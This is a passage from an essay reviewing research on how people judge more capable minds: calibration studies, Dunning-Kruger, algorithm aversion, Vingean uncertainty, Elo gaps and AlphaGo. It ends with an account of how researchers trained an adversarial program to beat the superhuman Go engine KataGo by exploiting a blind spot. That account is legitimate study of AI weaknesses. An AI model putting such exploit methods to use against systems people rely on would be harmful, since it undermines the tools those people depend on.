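Armstrong and Sotala returned to the subject with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), which examined five cases closely. One was the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer workshop, which gave AI its name. The organisers thought that ten researchers could make a significant advance in two months. They were as well qualified to judge as anyone, but they were still much too confident. Another case was Dreyfus, an outsider with a rude manner, whose account of what was wrong with the AI of his day held up well. Volunteers also scored the predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had made in 1999 for 2009, and rated fewer than half of them true or mostly true. The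 paper concluded that experts are poor at judging when AI will arrive and are generally overconfident, which in Moore and Healy's terms is overprecision. The paper recommended attaching more uncertainty to every kind of prediction about AI, whichever way it points.

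## 1954 to 2026: what psychology has found about judging superior ability

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded from five famous cases that AI experts were overconfident. Psychologists have measured the same overconfidence in thousands of people, using questions with known answers. They have also studied whether people recognise someone who knows more than they do, and whether people defer to a formula or program that outperforms them. Most of this research concerns quizzes, medical predictions and simple statistical models, so it bears on advanced AI only by analogy, and the analogy is better for some findings than others.

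### Calibration and question difficulty

Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reviewed the early experiments in *Calibration of Probabilities* (1976), and a 1982 edition extended the review to 1980. In a typical experiment, people chose between two answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and said how likely they were to be right, from 50% to 100%. In another common design, people gave a range that they were 98% sure contained a number they didn't know. The true value should have fallen outside the range 2% of the time, but it did so 20% to 50% of the time.

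People adjust their confidence to the difficulty of the questions, but not by enough. In 16 of the reviewers' own experiments, average accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. This pattern is called the hard-easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. To check whether it came from mixing hard and easy questions in one test, Lichtenstein and colleagues gave one group 50 hard questions and another group 50 easy ones, and found the same pattern.

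On questions nobody could answer, students were right no more often when they felt sure than when they didn't. Students judging whether a European or an Asian child had made a small drawing were right 53% of the time, and students predicting from a stock chart whether the price would be up or down three weeks later were right 47% of the time.

Knowing more about a subject improved calibration only by making the questions easier. Psychology graduate students answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge, and got 76% right on each set. Their confidence matched their accuracy no better on psychology, which suggests that expertise gave them no special sense of the limits of their knowledge. An AI researcher may therefore know far more about AI than an outsider and still be just as overconfident on questions that are equally hard for her.

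There are exceptions. Weather forecasters, who make forecasts daily and soon learn whether it rained, were quite well calibrated. More surprisingly, 150 Israeli students were also quite well calibrated when they put probabilities on 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and Russia. The students had no training in forecasting and were not experts in foreign affairs, and the reviewers had no explanation for the result.

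The choice of questions also affects how overconfident people appear. A test with many trick questions (are potatoes native to Ireland or Bolivia?) makes people look overconfident. Moore and Healy note that later researchers found less overconfidence when they drew questions at random from a subject people knew. This is a reason for caution about AI forecasts, since people usually write forecasting questions about the developments that seem most uncertain.

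Detecting poor calibration also takes a surprising amount of data. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a forecaster who says 20% when she should say 35%, and 80% when she should say 70%. On a test of 100 questions, she could have up to a 50% chance of appearing perfectly calibrated. Few people who forecast AI have close to 100 scored predictions, so we can learn little about their calibration from a good or bad run of a dozen.

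None of this implies a bias towards low estimates. The weather forecasters did show a slight, consistent bias in one direction, and the reviewers tentatively suggested that forecasters might rather be wrong about rain than wrong about a dry day. If so, whether someone overestimates or underestimates AI may depend on which mistake would embarrass her more.

### Why people can overrate themselves and rank themselves too low

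Moore and Healy proposed a model that explains, without appealing to vanity, why overestimation so often occurs with underplacement, and underestimation with overplacement. It mainly assumes that people have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everyone else's.

Suppose a student expects to get 5 out of 10 on a quiz. Her score depends on how easy the quiz is for everyone and on her own skill or luck. After taking it she has an impression of how she did, but she knows that the impression may be off, so she settles between it and her earlier expectation:

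estimate = w × earlier expectation + (1 − w) × impression

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and it is larger when the information is poorer. It is therefore larger when she estimates someone else's score, because all she has to go on is how easy the quiz seemed to her. With invented weights of 0.1 for herself and 0.3 for others, the results are:

| | Typical score | Estimate of own score | Estimate of another's score |
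|---|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 9 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| Hard quiz | 1 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

A student who scored 9 on an easy quiz underestimates her score but still wrongly believes that she beat the others. On a hard quiz, students overestimate their scores and wrongly believe that the others beat them.

Moore and Healy tested this on 82 students, who each took 18 ten-question quizzes and earned money for accurate estimates. On the easy quizzes, where the average score was 8.86, students underestimated their own scores by 0.22 points and overplaced themselves by 0.48. On the hard quizzes, where the average was 0.71, they overestimated their scores by 0.79 and underplaced themselves by 1.36. On the medium quizzes, both errors were close to zero. The students did not get better at estimating their scores with practice.

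Overprecision was much more consistent. Students were on average 90.5% confident that their ranges contained the true score, but the ranges did so only 73.1% of the time. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy on quizzes of every difficulty, in every round, and for estimates of both their own scores and other people's. Overprecision has also replicated best of the three kinds of overconfidence. The first two reverse when the task changes, whereas changing how people are asked for a range only changes how much overprecision they show. Seeing the quiz reduced it, with students' ranges containing the score 55.1% of the time beforehand and 85.6% afterwards. People estimating what an unreleased AI system will be able to do are more like the students who had not yet seen the quiz.

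The model could also explain why people might repeatedly underestimate AI. If they base their expectations mostly on older systems, and each system is much better than the last, their estimates will be too low each time. If progress stalled after a period of excitement, their estimates would be too high for the same reason. This explanation extends Moore and Healy's theory and is not a finding, but it fits both the chess players who underrated programs and the enthusiasts who expected thinking machines by 1970.

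It also complicates optimism bias, which Critch lists in *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*. Optimism bias is people's tendency to believe that they are less at risk than their peers of misfortunes such as cancer. Moore and Healy point out that people who believe this often overestimate their own risk too. Smokers, for example, overestimate their chance of lung cancer and think that other smokers' chances are higher still. So optimism bias gives a reason to expect each laboratory to think its systems are safer than its rivals', but much less reason to expect everyone in the industry to underestimate the danger.

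### Weak and strong performers looking at other people's answers

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that in some fields people need the same knowledge to do a task well as to tell whether someone else has done it well. For example, you need to know the rules of grammar both to write grammatical English and to spot mistakes in it. People who lack a skill would then have trouble judging it in themselves or anyone else. If this holds for people evaluating AI, it would be more damaging than vanity, because humble evaluators would have the same trouble.

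In one of Kruger and Dunning's experiments, 45 Cornell undergraduates took a 20-question test of logical reasoning. The weakest quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average, below about 88% of the participants, but guessed that they were at the 62nd. They thought they had answered an average of 14.2 questions correctly, but the actual average was 9.6. The strongest quarter underrated themselves, guessing the 68th percentile when they were at the 86th.

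Kruger and Dunning's grammar experiment is the one that bears most directly on judging superior ability. Several weeks after 84 students took a grammar test, the researchers invited back the weakest quarter (17 students) and the strongest (19). The students each graded five classmates' tests, which represented the range of scores in the class, and then rated their own performance again. The strong students' grades tracked the true scores fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.37 for the weak students.

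The two groups also drew different lessons from what they saw:

| | Weakest quarter | Strongest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Actual percentile on the test | 10 | 89 |
| Own estimate before grading | 61 | 70 |
| Own estimate after grading | 65 | 80 |

The strong students raised their estimates by about 10 points, towards the truth. The weak students did not lower their estimates, even though they had just read answers better than their own. The small rise in their estimates was not statistically significant, so it is safest to say that they learned nothing.

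The strong students had estimated their own raw scores almost exactly, but had assumed that their classmates found the test as easy as they did. Looking at the classmates' work corrected this. Experts who assume that others share their ability will therefore overrate others, which is the opposite of hubris. The error that matters for the argument about AI is the weak students' failure to recognise superior work when they saw it.

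### The Cassandra quandary

Dunning later studied this failure with Jeremy Cone under the name "the Cassandra quandary", after the prophetess in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed. They reported that people are better at spotting those who know less than they do than those who know more. Dunning's chapter *On Identifying Human Capital* (2015) argues more generally that because most people judging expertise have flawed expertise themselves, they miss genius in others and fail to recognise superior ideas.

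For example, suppose a grader has answered six of ten questions correctly and marks other people's papers against her own answers. A perfect paper agrees with hers on six questions and differs on four. She counts the four differences as mistakes and gives it six out of ten. Another paper has only three right answers, all to questions she also got right, and its mistakes are different from hers. She gives it three out of ten, which is correct.

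This is the worst case, because people can often recognise a right answer that they could not have found. A crossword solver stuck on a clue usually knows at once when a friend has got it. And a grader with an answer key doesn't need to know the answers herself. The problem is therefore likely to be small where a test or a formal proof can show whether an AI system's answer is right, and larger where the only check is the opinion of someone who knows less than the system.

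Kruger and Dunning also set limits on their claim. They doubted that many readers would challenge Michael Jordan at basketball, since anybody can see who is winning without being able to play well. People who cannot even begin a task, such as translating Slovenian proverbs, don't imagine that they are good at it either. The risk of misjudgment is greatest when a person knows enough to form an opinion but not enough to see what is wrong with it. The Cassandra findings deserve less weight than the Dunning-Kruger effect, which is itself disputed, because Dunning has described them mainly in reviews of his own work.

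### What survives the statistical criticism

Critics argue that much of the pattern Kruger and Dunning found would appear even if weak performers were no worse than others at judging their own ability. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation*, an essay by the economist Blair Fix, bases this argument on how the results are charted. A person's error is her guess minus her score, so comparing the error with the score puts the score on both sides of the comparison and produces a relationship even in random numbers.

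The logic experiment shows how strong this criticism is. On average, students placed their test scores at the 61st percentile. If every student had made exactly that guess, regardless of how she did, the weakest quarter would have seemed almost as overconfident as they actually did, since their real average guess was 62. The only sign of self-knowledge is that the strongest quarter guessed somewhat higher, at 68.

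In 2006 Katherine Burson, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman showed that the pattern also depends on how hard the task is. When a task was hard enough that most people thought they had done badly, weak performers were about right to rank themselves low, and strong performers judged their rank less accurately. In 2020 Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski compared the self-rated and tested intelligence of 929 people, using methods that avoid the artefact. They found little sign that people of low intelligence were especially bad at judging their own intelligence.

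Kruger and Dunning had anticipated part of this. In another experiment, 140 students took a test of ten logic puzzles. Half of them then read a short lesson on how to solve such puzzles, and all of them looked through their own tests again. The weakest students who had the lesson cut their estimate from about five puzzles solved to about one, close to the truth, while those without it hardly changed theirs. The lesson should have made no difference if the weak students had overrated themselves only through statistical noise. A 2021 reanalysis by Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths, with two large replications, also supported a modest version of the claim, in which weak performers are somewhat worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

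Fix's criticism does not apply to the grammar experiment's most relevant result either, because the weak students were grading other people and their own scores were not part of the calculation. However, that result comes from only 36 students. The weak students still ranked themselves below where the strong ones ranked themselves, so the data never supported the popular version, in which incompetent people think they are the best. The evidence still supports two narrower findings. People's opinions of their own rank follow their actual rank only loosely, and people who know little about a subject judge other people's answers in it less accurately.

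### Formulas, algorithms and the people they outperform

Until recently, most of the systems that outdid professionals at judgement were simple formulas. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a patient would respond to treatment, a student would get good grades or a released prisoner would reoffend. Either an expert weighed the information in her head, or a clerk put it through a formula fitted to earlier cases. In nearly all of the about twenty studies Meehl reviewed, the formula did at least as well as the expert.

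Later research supported him. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 comparisons between expert judgment and mechanical prediction. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Experts did clearly better in only 8 comparisons, mechanical prediction did clearly better in about half of the rest, and the others were rough ties.

Many clinicians carried on as before, and Meehl complained about it for decades. This is some of the best evidence that people underrate systems better than themselves, because the clinicians were trained, the stakes were real, and the evidence against them was public. But they had motives other than a low opinion of the formula. Some thought it inhumane to treat a patient as a number, and some stood to lose status or work. They also had one respectable reason, which is that a formula can miss a decisive fact. In Meehl's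 example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, and someone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. But experts think they have found such exceptions far more often than they have.

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tested whether people avoid formulas because they have seen them make mistakes. In some of their experiments, participants used business students' applications to predict how well the students would do. Some participants first saw a statistical model's predictions and how close each one had come. All then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or a person's. Those who had seen the model perform were much less likely to choose it, even though they had often seen it beat the person. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. People lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a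 person who made the same mistake.

Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (of Moore and Healy) reported nearly the opposite. They asked people to make estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice and let them revise. Everyone got the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. On average, participants moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people. The researchers called this algorithm appreciation.

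The two results conflict less than their names suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and Dietvorst's participants were also fairly willing to rely on the model if they had not seen it make any. The studies also differed in whom the algorithm was compared with. Algorithm appreciation weakened when Logg's participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and it disappeared among national security professionals who made forecasts for a living. The professionals discounted all advice, including the algorithm's, and were less accurate than the amateurs as a result. People seem more willing to rank a machine above a stranger than above themselves, which is closer to hubris than a general distrust of machines would be.

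Researchers have also studied the opposite error, automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume all is well when it gives no warning, instead of checking for oneself. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid that was usually right and some without one. Students with the aid caught only 59% of the problems it failed to flag, while students without it caught 97% of the same problems. When the aid recommended something wrong, most students did it even though their gauges showed that it was wrong.

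Experience gives some protection against following an AI system's wrong suggestions. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, about 80% of readings were correct, whatever the radiologist's experience. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists and 45% for very experienced ones. But in another experiment reported that year, by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists gave an AI system's predictions too little weight relative to their own reading, and so gained less from them than they could have.

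Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. The pair tended to do better than people alone when people were the stronger party, but worse than AI alone when the AI was stronger. When the AI was stronger, people must have overruled it when it was right, or failed to follow it, often enough to outweigh the errors they caught. They might have done so because they underrated a superior system, or because they had difficulty telling its good answers from its bad ones.

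### How people rate current AI systems

Unlike Meehl's formulas, language models produce fluent explanations whether or not their answers are right. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people language models' answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions, along with the models' usual explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations raised people's confidence but were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigned to its answers, people's ratings came much closer to the models' actual accuracy.

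Skilled users can misjudge their tools in the same direction. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed for a randomly chosen half. They expected the tools to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards thought they had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The tools were from early 2025. In February 2026 METR wrote that AI was probably speeding developers up by then, though it couldn't make a reliable comparison because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. The trial is therefore poor evidence about what AI can do in late 2026, but it is still good evidence that people can use a system for hours, on work they understand, and be wrong about whether it helped.

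Like Kruger and Dunning, Daniela Fernandes and colleagues studied how well people judge their own performance, but their 2026 study tested people using AI. The 246 participants solved 20 logic problems from a law school admission test with help from ChatGPT. They scored about 3 points more than a comparison group who had worked without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Those who knew more about AI judged their performance less accurately. Participants may have overrated the AI, themselves or the combination, and the study can't fully separate these. But it counts against the idea that familiarity with AI is enough to correct people's judgement of it.

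The clearest recent example of the opposite error is a 2024 study in which Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult cases to diagnose. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone, given a carefully written prompt, scored about 90%. Access to a system that could outperform them barely improved the physicians' scores. Some may not have known how to use it well, so the result does not prove that they underestimated it. But if they had known how well it would do, many would presumably have relied on it more.

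These results seem less contradictory if people trust a system most when they have no strong opinion of their own, and least when it contradicts a view they already hold. A trivia player who has no idea of the answer believes the chatbot, while a doctor who has settled on a diagnosis keeps it when a system disagrees. The same person could make both errors. This doesn't explain everything, since the programmers in METR's trial had plenty of expertise and still overrated their tools.

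Ratings of danger show a different pattern from ratings of ability. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, reviewed surveys and forecasts and found that both experts and the public rated AI above other threats to human survival. In one set of surveys, AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while nuclear experts put the chance from nuclear technology at 0.55%. College graduates gave 2% for AI. These are medians of widely varying answers, and nobody yet knows whether they are too high or too low. Still, the respondents seem to accept that a machine could threaten them.

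### Tetlock's experts and people who build AI

In the largest test of expert forecasting, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports that events the experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and events they called certain or nearly certain failed to happen more than a quarter of the time. The experts did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules that projected recent trends forward. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than well-read people from other fields.

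Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them. The foxes were better calibrated. The hedgehogs did worst when they made long-range predictions about their own specialities, where they knew enough to explain away evidence that did not fit their idea.

Tetlock's results are compatible with AI engineers knowing more than other people about the systems they build. His experts mostly predicted elections, wars and economic changes that they could neither observe closely nor experiment on. An engineer can run a model on a task and find out the same day whether it succeeds. Like a weather forecaster, she gets quick, clear feedback on such questions, so Tetlock's results give no reason to expect her to be badly calibrated on them. She loses this advantage when she predicts what a model twice as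 capable will do, or how a system will behave in a situation nobody has tried. She then gets little feedback, and gets it late, as the political experts did.

Overprecision is likely to carry over to judgements about advanced AI because it appears in both students and professionals, for both quantities and events. People who avoid it have usually had frequent practice with prompt feedback, and no one has had that practice in estimating the abilities of a system that does not yet exist.

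There is much weaker evidence that people consistently underrate machines. Clinicians ignored formulas that outperformed them, and physicians gained little from a model that outperformed them, but people have trusted pilots' aids, chatbots and coding tools more than their performance justified. In the grammar experiment and the Cassandra work, people marked down correct answers because they could not see why the answers were right. This is the failure most specific to superior ability. It does not depend on the judge being proud or the performer being a machine, and it should become more common as AI systems answer more questions that their evaluators cannot.

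## 2001 to 2019: why a cleverer opponent is hard to predict

In Kruger and Dunning's grammar experiment, weak students failed to recognise answers better than their own because they lacked the knowledge to check them. From 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more general argument, much of which would apply even to an observer with no psychological biases.

Yudkowsky started from psychology. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he warned against predicting a machine by picturing a person in its place. He extended the warning in a chapter on AI (Yudkowsky 2006), published in 2008 in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He argued that people evolved among other people, so they predict a mind by unconsciously imagining themselves in its position. He cited a 1996 experiment in which Justin Barrett and Frank Keil told people stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every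 square centimetre of the Earth. People who retold the stories or answered questions about them still tended to give Uncomp human limits, though less so than people who heard the same stories about God. This is weak evidence that people underestimate cleverer systems, because misremembering a story about an imaginary computer is different from misjudging a real one.

Yudkowsky thought the word "intelligence" made matters worse. It makes people think of the difference between Einstein and an average person, when the difference between people and other animals is far larger. Someone who thinks this way pictures a superhuman AI as brilliant at chess and mathematics, but not as unusually persuasive or good at long-term strategy. He said this mistake could lead to catastrophe if someone builds a powerful machine and takes too little care over what it does because they don't believe it could hurt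 them. He added that it also makes people underrate the good AI could do, including against other threats to humanity.

### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

The part of the case that doesn't depend on bias takes its name from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge once proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell turned it down with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In *Vingean uncertainty*, an article from Arbital, a reference site for which he wrote in the 2010s, Yudkowsky turned the writer's difficulty into an argument, with IBM's Deep Blue as the example:

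1. Suppose that an observer could predict, without a computer's help, the move Deep Blue would make in any position.
2. She could sit down at a board and make those moves herself.
3. She would then play as well as Deep Blue.
4. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue must fail to predict at least some of its moves.

The argument is valid, and it explains why Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves. But it shows only that the weaker player will fail to predict some of the stronger player's moves. A club player can predict many of them, such as the recapture of a queen. She can't predict the moves that depend on something she hasn't seen, and she doesn't know in advance which those will be.

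The same observer can still be confident about how the game will end. In his chapter, Yudkowsky compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend through an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict a single turn but expects to arrive at the airport, and would be just as confident if the friend had set out from a different house.

He shows that this is odder than it sounds by inventing a second player called RandomBlue. On each turn of a game against Deep Blue, an observer writes down how likely she thinks each legal move is. If there are 20 legal moves and she has no idea which it will choose, she gives each of them 5%. RandomBlue then picks its move at random, using those probabilities. Her expectations of the two players are identical on any one turn, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue easily. A perfect reasoner could not hold both sets of beliefs, because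 her beliefs about the moves would already determine her beliefs about the result. The observer can, because she lacks the computing power to work out what her beliefs about single moves imply for a whole game.

Surprises from the two players also call for opposite reactions. If RandomBlue makes a move she thought very unlikely, the random choice was probably a bad one, and she becomes more hopeful. If Deep Blue makes such a move, it has probably found something in the position that she missed.

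Predicting the result requires knowing what the stronger player wants. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win because they had built it to. If the friend has secretly decided to drive to the beach, the passenger will be wrong about the destination as well as the turns. Yudkowsky uses the name "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake" for the mistake of assuming that a system will do something because it can. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes. An observer can't use Vingean uncertainty, which concerns capability, to predict what a system will bring about if she knows nothing about its propensities. Yudkowsky thinks she could still infer something about the system. Someone who found a well-designed alien machine full of superconducting cables could infer that its builders were clever,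 and that it moved power around efficiently, without learning its purpose.

### What a rating gap predicts

Chess players can use Elo ratings to calculate how confident a weaker observer should be about the result of a game. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised the rating system, and the United States Chess Federation adopted it in 1960.

Give each player a strength *s*, and suppose that when A plays B, A's expected score is

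s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player three times as strong as her opponent then expects to score three quarters of the points. Ratings put strength on a scale where every 400 points multiply it by ten, so that s = 10^(R/400) for a player rated R. If A's rating exceeds B's by *d* points, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by s(A) gives

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(-d/400))

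(Elo himself used a slightly different curve, and this is the version in common use now.)

| Rating gap d | 10^(-d/400) | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.316 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

A player rated 200 points below her opponent can expect to score about 24 points in a hundred games, or one point if the gap is 800.

After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant such as 20. With K at 20, a player who beats someone rated 400 points above her gains about 18 points, and if she loses, as expected, she drops about 2. The calculation doesn't use the moves, so given only the two ratings, a child who barely knows the rules can forecast the result as well as a grandmaster can. People can therefore know something about a superior mind, but their confidence comes from a long record of results,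 which nobody has for a system that doesn't exist yet.

No such scale covers business, war or politics. Elo's method needs many contests under the same rules, with an agreed winner and equal starting resources. It also assumes that strength is a single number, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will beat C even more often. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that no measure of performance is meaningful across the space of possible minds, and treats chess ratings as a narrower substitute. According to an article in The New Atlantis, no scientific evidence supports ranking a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla on a single scale of intelligence.

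Yudkowsky has proposed a substitute for ratings, which measures optimization by the share of all possible outcomes that an agent would like at least as much as the one it brought about. The smaller the share, the more bits of optimization the agent has exerted. A share of one in a million is about 20 bits, since 2^20 is about a million. This works for a puzzle with a known number of arrangements. For a government or a company, nobody knows how to list the possible outcomes or how to weight them, so the number of bits would depend on who drew up the list. People who describe a future system as "far more capable" than humans are therefore speaking with the confidence that a rating gap would justify, without having measured one.

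### Unlisted options and the room above human skill

In real life a cleverer opponent might also do things that its rivals have not considered. Yudkowsky notes that humans beat lions with weapons, which no lion could have foreseen, rather than with better claws. He mocks the saying that intelligence is no match for a gun, "as if guns had grown on trees", because it took intelligence to invent them.

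Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent "uncontainable" in a domain if its opponents can't imagine everything it might do there. A modern chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board but not in the wider world, because the novice knows that the program won't knock over the board. How much an agent can surprise people therefore depends on what it can act on as well as on how clever it is. *What is Vinge's principle?* calls a domain "rich" if, for example, what people know about how it works doesn't let them set absolute limits on what is achievable, as in geopolitics. A domain is also rich if people are still discovering better strategies in it. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because a person who knows the perfect strategy can't lose to anyone.

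Arbital also notes that a system could be less competent than a person overall and still be unpredictable, because it searches for strategies in places that people find hard to search.

Yudkowsky also argues that people put skilled humans too near the top of the range of possible ability. In his picture, the distance from "village idiot" to Einstein fits into a small dot on the range from amoeba to human. This combines two separate claims, that the best humans are far below the limit and that humans differ very little from one another.

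Chess supports the first claim but gives little support to the second. The best engines play hundreds of points above any human champion. But Grace (2022) reports in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that the gap between the best and worst human players is about 2,000 points, which means odds of 100,000 to 1 under Elo's formula. The gap between amateur and random play is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points, though she admits these figures are guesses from an internet forum. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s and beat the world champion in 1997, so they took about four decades to cross the human range. If other skills are like chess, people would have time to notice a machine reaching ordinary human ability before it surpassed the best humans. They would then be less surprised than in Yudkowsky's picture, but a champion could still believe that nobody could play much better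 than he does.

### AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

In March 2016 the South Korean champion Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, publicly tested that belief by playing five games in Seoul against AlphaGo, a Go program from the Google company DeepMind. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs of the time, guessed that a machine would need about ten more years to beat a top professional without a handicap.

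Lee predicted in February that he would win 5–0 or 4–1, and most professionals who commented agreed that he would win. Just before the match, after DeepMind had explained how the program worked, he said he was less sure of a 5–0 score. AlphaGo won the first three games and the match 4–1. Scoring four out of five corresponds to a rating advantage of about 240 points. Taken literally, Lee's 4–1 prediction put him about 240 points above AlphaGo, and he performed about 240 points below it. He therefore misjudged the difference by about 480 points, though five games are too few to estimate this precisely.

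Lee's error was more understandable than the score makes it look. He had studied the games in which AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 the previous October, and he was right to think he could beat the program that played them. DeepMind later rated that version at 3,144 and the version that played in Seoul at 3,739. The newer version would score about 97% against the older one by Elo's formula. These ratings come largely from programs playing one another and may exaggerate the gain against humans, but the program had clearly improved a great deal in five months. Lee's estimate stayed too close to his old information, as in Moore and Healy's model, and vanity doesn't seem to have made him misread the October games.

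The most famous move was move 37 of the second game, when AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Players rarely do this so early, because it lets the opponent take secure territory along the side. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, said he didn't know whether it was good or bad, and his co-commentator Chris Garlock thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui was puzzled too at first, then called it beautiful. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo estimated that a human would play the move about one time in ten thousand. The stone proved useful later, and AlphaGo won the game.

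The commentators reacted much as the theory of Vingean uncertainty would predict. They could not have foreseen the move, and those who judged it by conventional play underrated it. But they did not dismiss it for long, and the experts among them could appreciate it once they had studied the position. Experts get this chance in Go because each game ends within hours with a result nobody can dispute.

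The fourth game fits the theory less well. On move 78, Lee wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's. AlphaGo had also put the chance of a human playing this move at about one in ten thousand. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that the program made a mistake on its next move, but that its estimate of its winning chances stayed around 70% until about move 87 before falling sharply. AlphaGo then made several moves that baffled the commentators and really were bad. Lee, the weaker player, had found a move that AlphaGo missed. Anyone who assumed that AlphaGo's strange moves must be deep would have been wrong this time, as Kasparov probably was about Deep Blue's.

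Yudkowsky overestimated AlphaGo during the match. While it was winning the third game, he wrote that Lee was probably "far outclassed by a superhuman player". But Lee won one of the five games, and he would have had only about a 5% chance of winning any if the rating gap had been 800 points. Within a year, Yudkowsky's description was accurate. A newer version won all 60 of its fast online games against leading professionals, and in May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0. When Lee retired in 2019, he called AI "an entity that cannot be defeated".

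### Games with a handicap

Lee was right about even games. A head start changes the result and provides a way to measure how large a disadvantage superior skill can overcome.

In January 2016 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best human chess players, played four games against the engine Komodo, which started with handicaps such as a missing pawn. He drew three and lost one. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon, who would have had almost no chance against Komodo in an even match, beat it 5–1 when it started without a knight.

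The next engine could overcome that handicap. Komodo's calculations assumed that its opponent would reply well, so in a lost position they rated almost every move as equally bad. Volunteers on the Leela Chess Zero project instead trained versions of their engine to play from a knight down against fallible opponents, keeping the position complicated and avoiding exchanges. Since 2024 these versions have won most of their fast games against grandmasters on the website Lichess, and Nakamura was among those who lost. A version that starts without its queen beats many experienced amateurs. Anyone who had taken Smerdon's result as the limit of what skill could overcome would have underestimated the later engines. Still, humans do better with more time to think, and some handicaps are too large for any engine, since a bare king can't give checkmate.

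Go shows a similar pattern. In January 2018 Ke Jie lost to Tencent's program Fine Art despite starting with a two-stone advantage. In Lee's farewell match in December 2019, the South Korean program HanDol gave him two stones in the first and third games, and he won the first and lost the third. Go players have an old saying that a top professional would need three or four stones to hold his own against God. If professionals really believed this, they had estimated fairly well how much stronger than them a player could be, before they had seen a machine play at that level.

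These results bear on AI because people would start any conflict with a large advantage in resources. They own the computers, money, factories and armies. If that advantage is big enough, it could outweigh a big gap in ability. The comparison fails where a player can gain more resources during the conflict. A chess engine can't persuade its opponent to give up a rook, but an AI system that deals with people might persuade some of them to give it money or access.

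### Amateurs who beat superhuman Go programs

Russell wrote in 2019 that people can't just switch off a superintelligent machine, any more than they can beat AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares". In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found a way to beat AlphaGo's successors.

Researchers trained a second program to beat KataGo, a free Go program stronger than any human professional. Their program learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength. It was otherwise a weak player that amateurs could beat easily. It won by luring KataGo into surrounding a small group of its stones, then building a larger ring around KataGo's surrounding stones and capturing them all. KataGo didn't respond to the danger even when the ring was nearly complete, though a human player of modest skill would have seen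 it.

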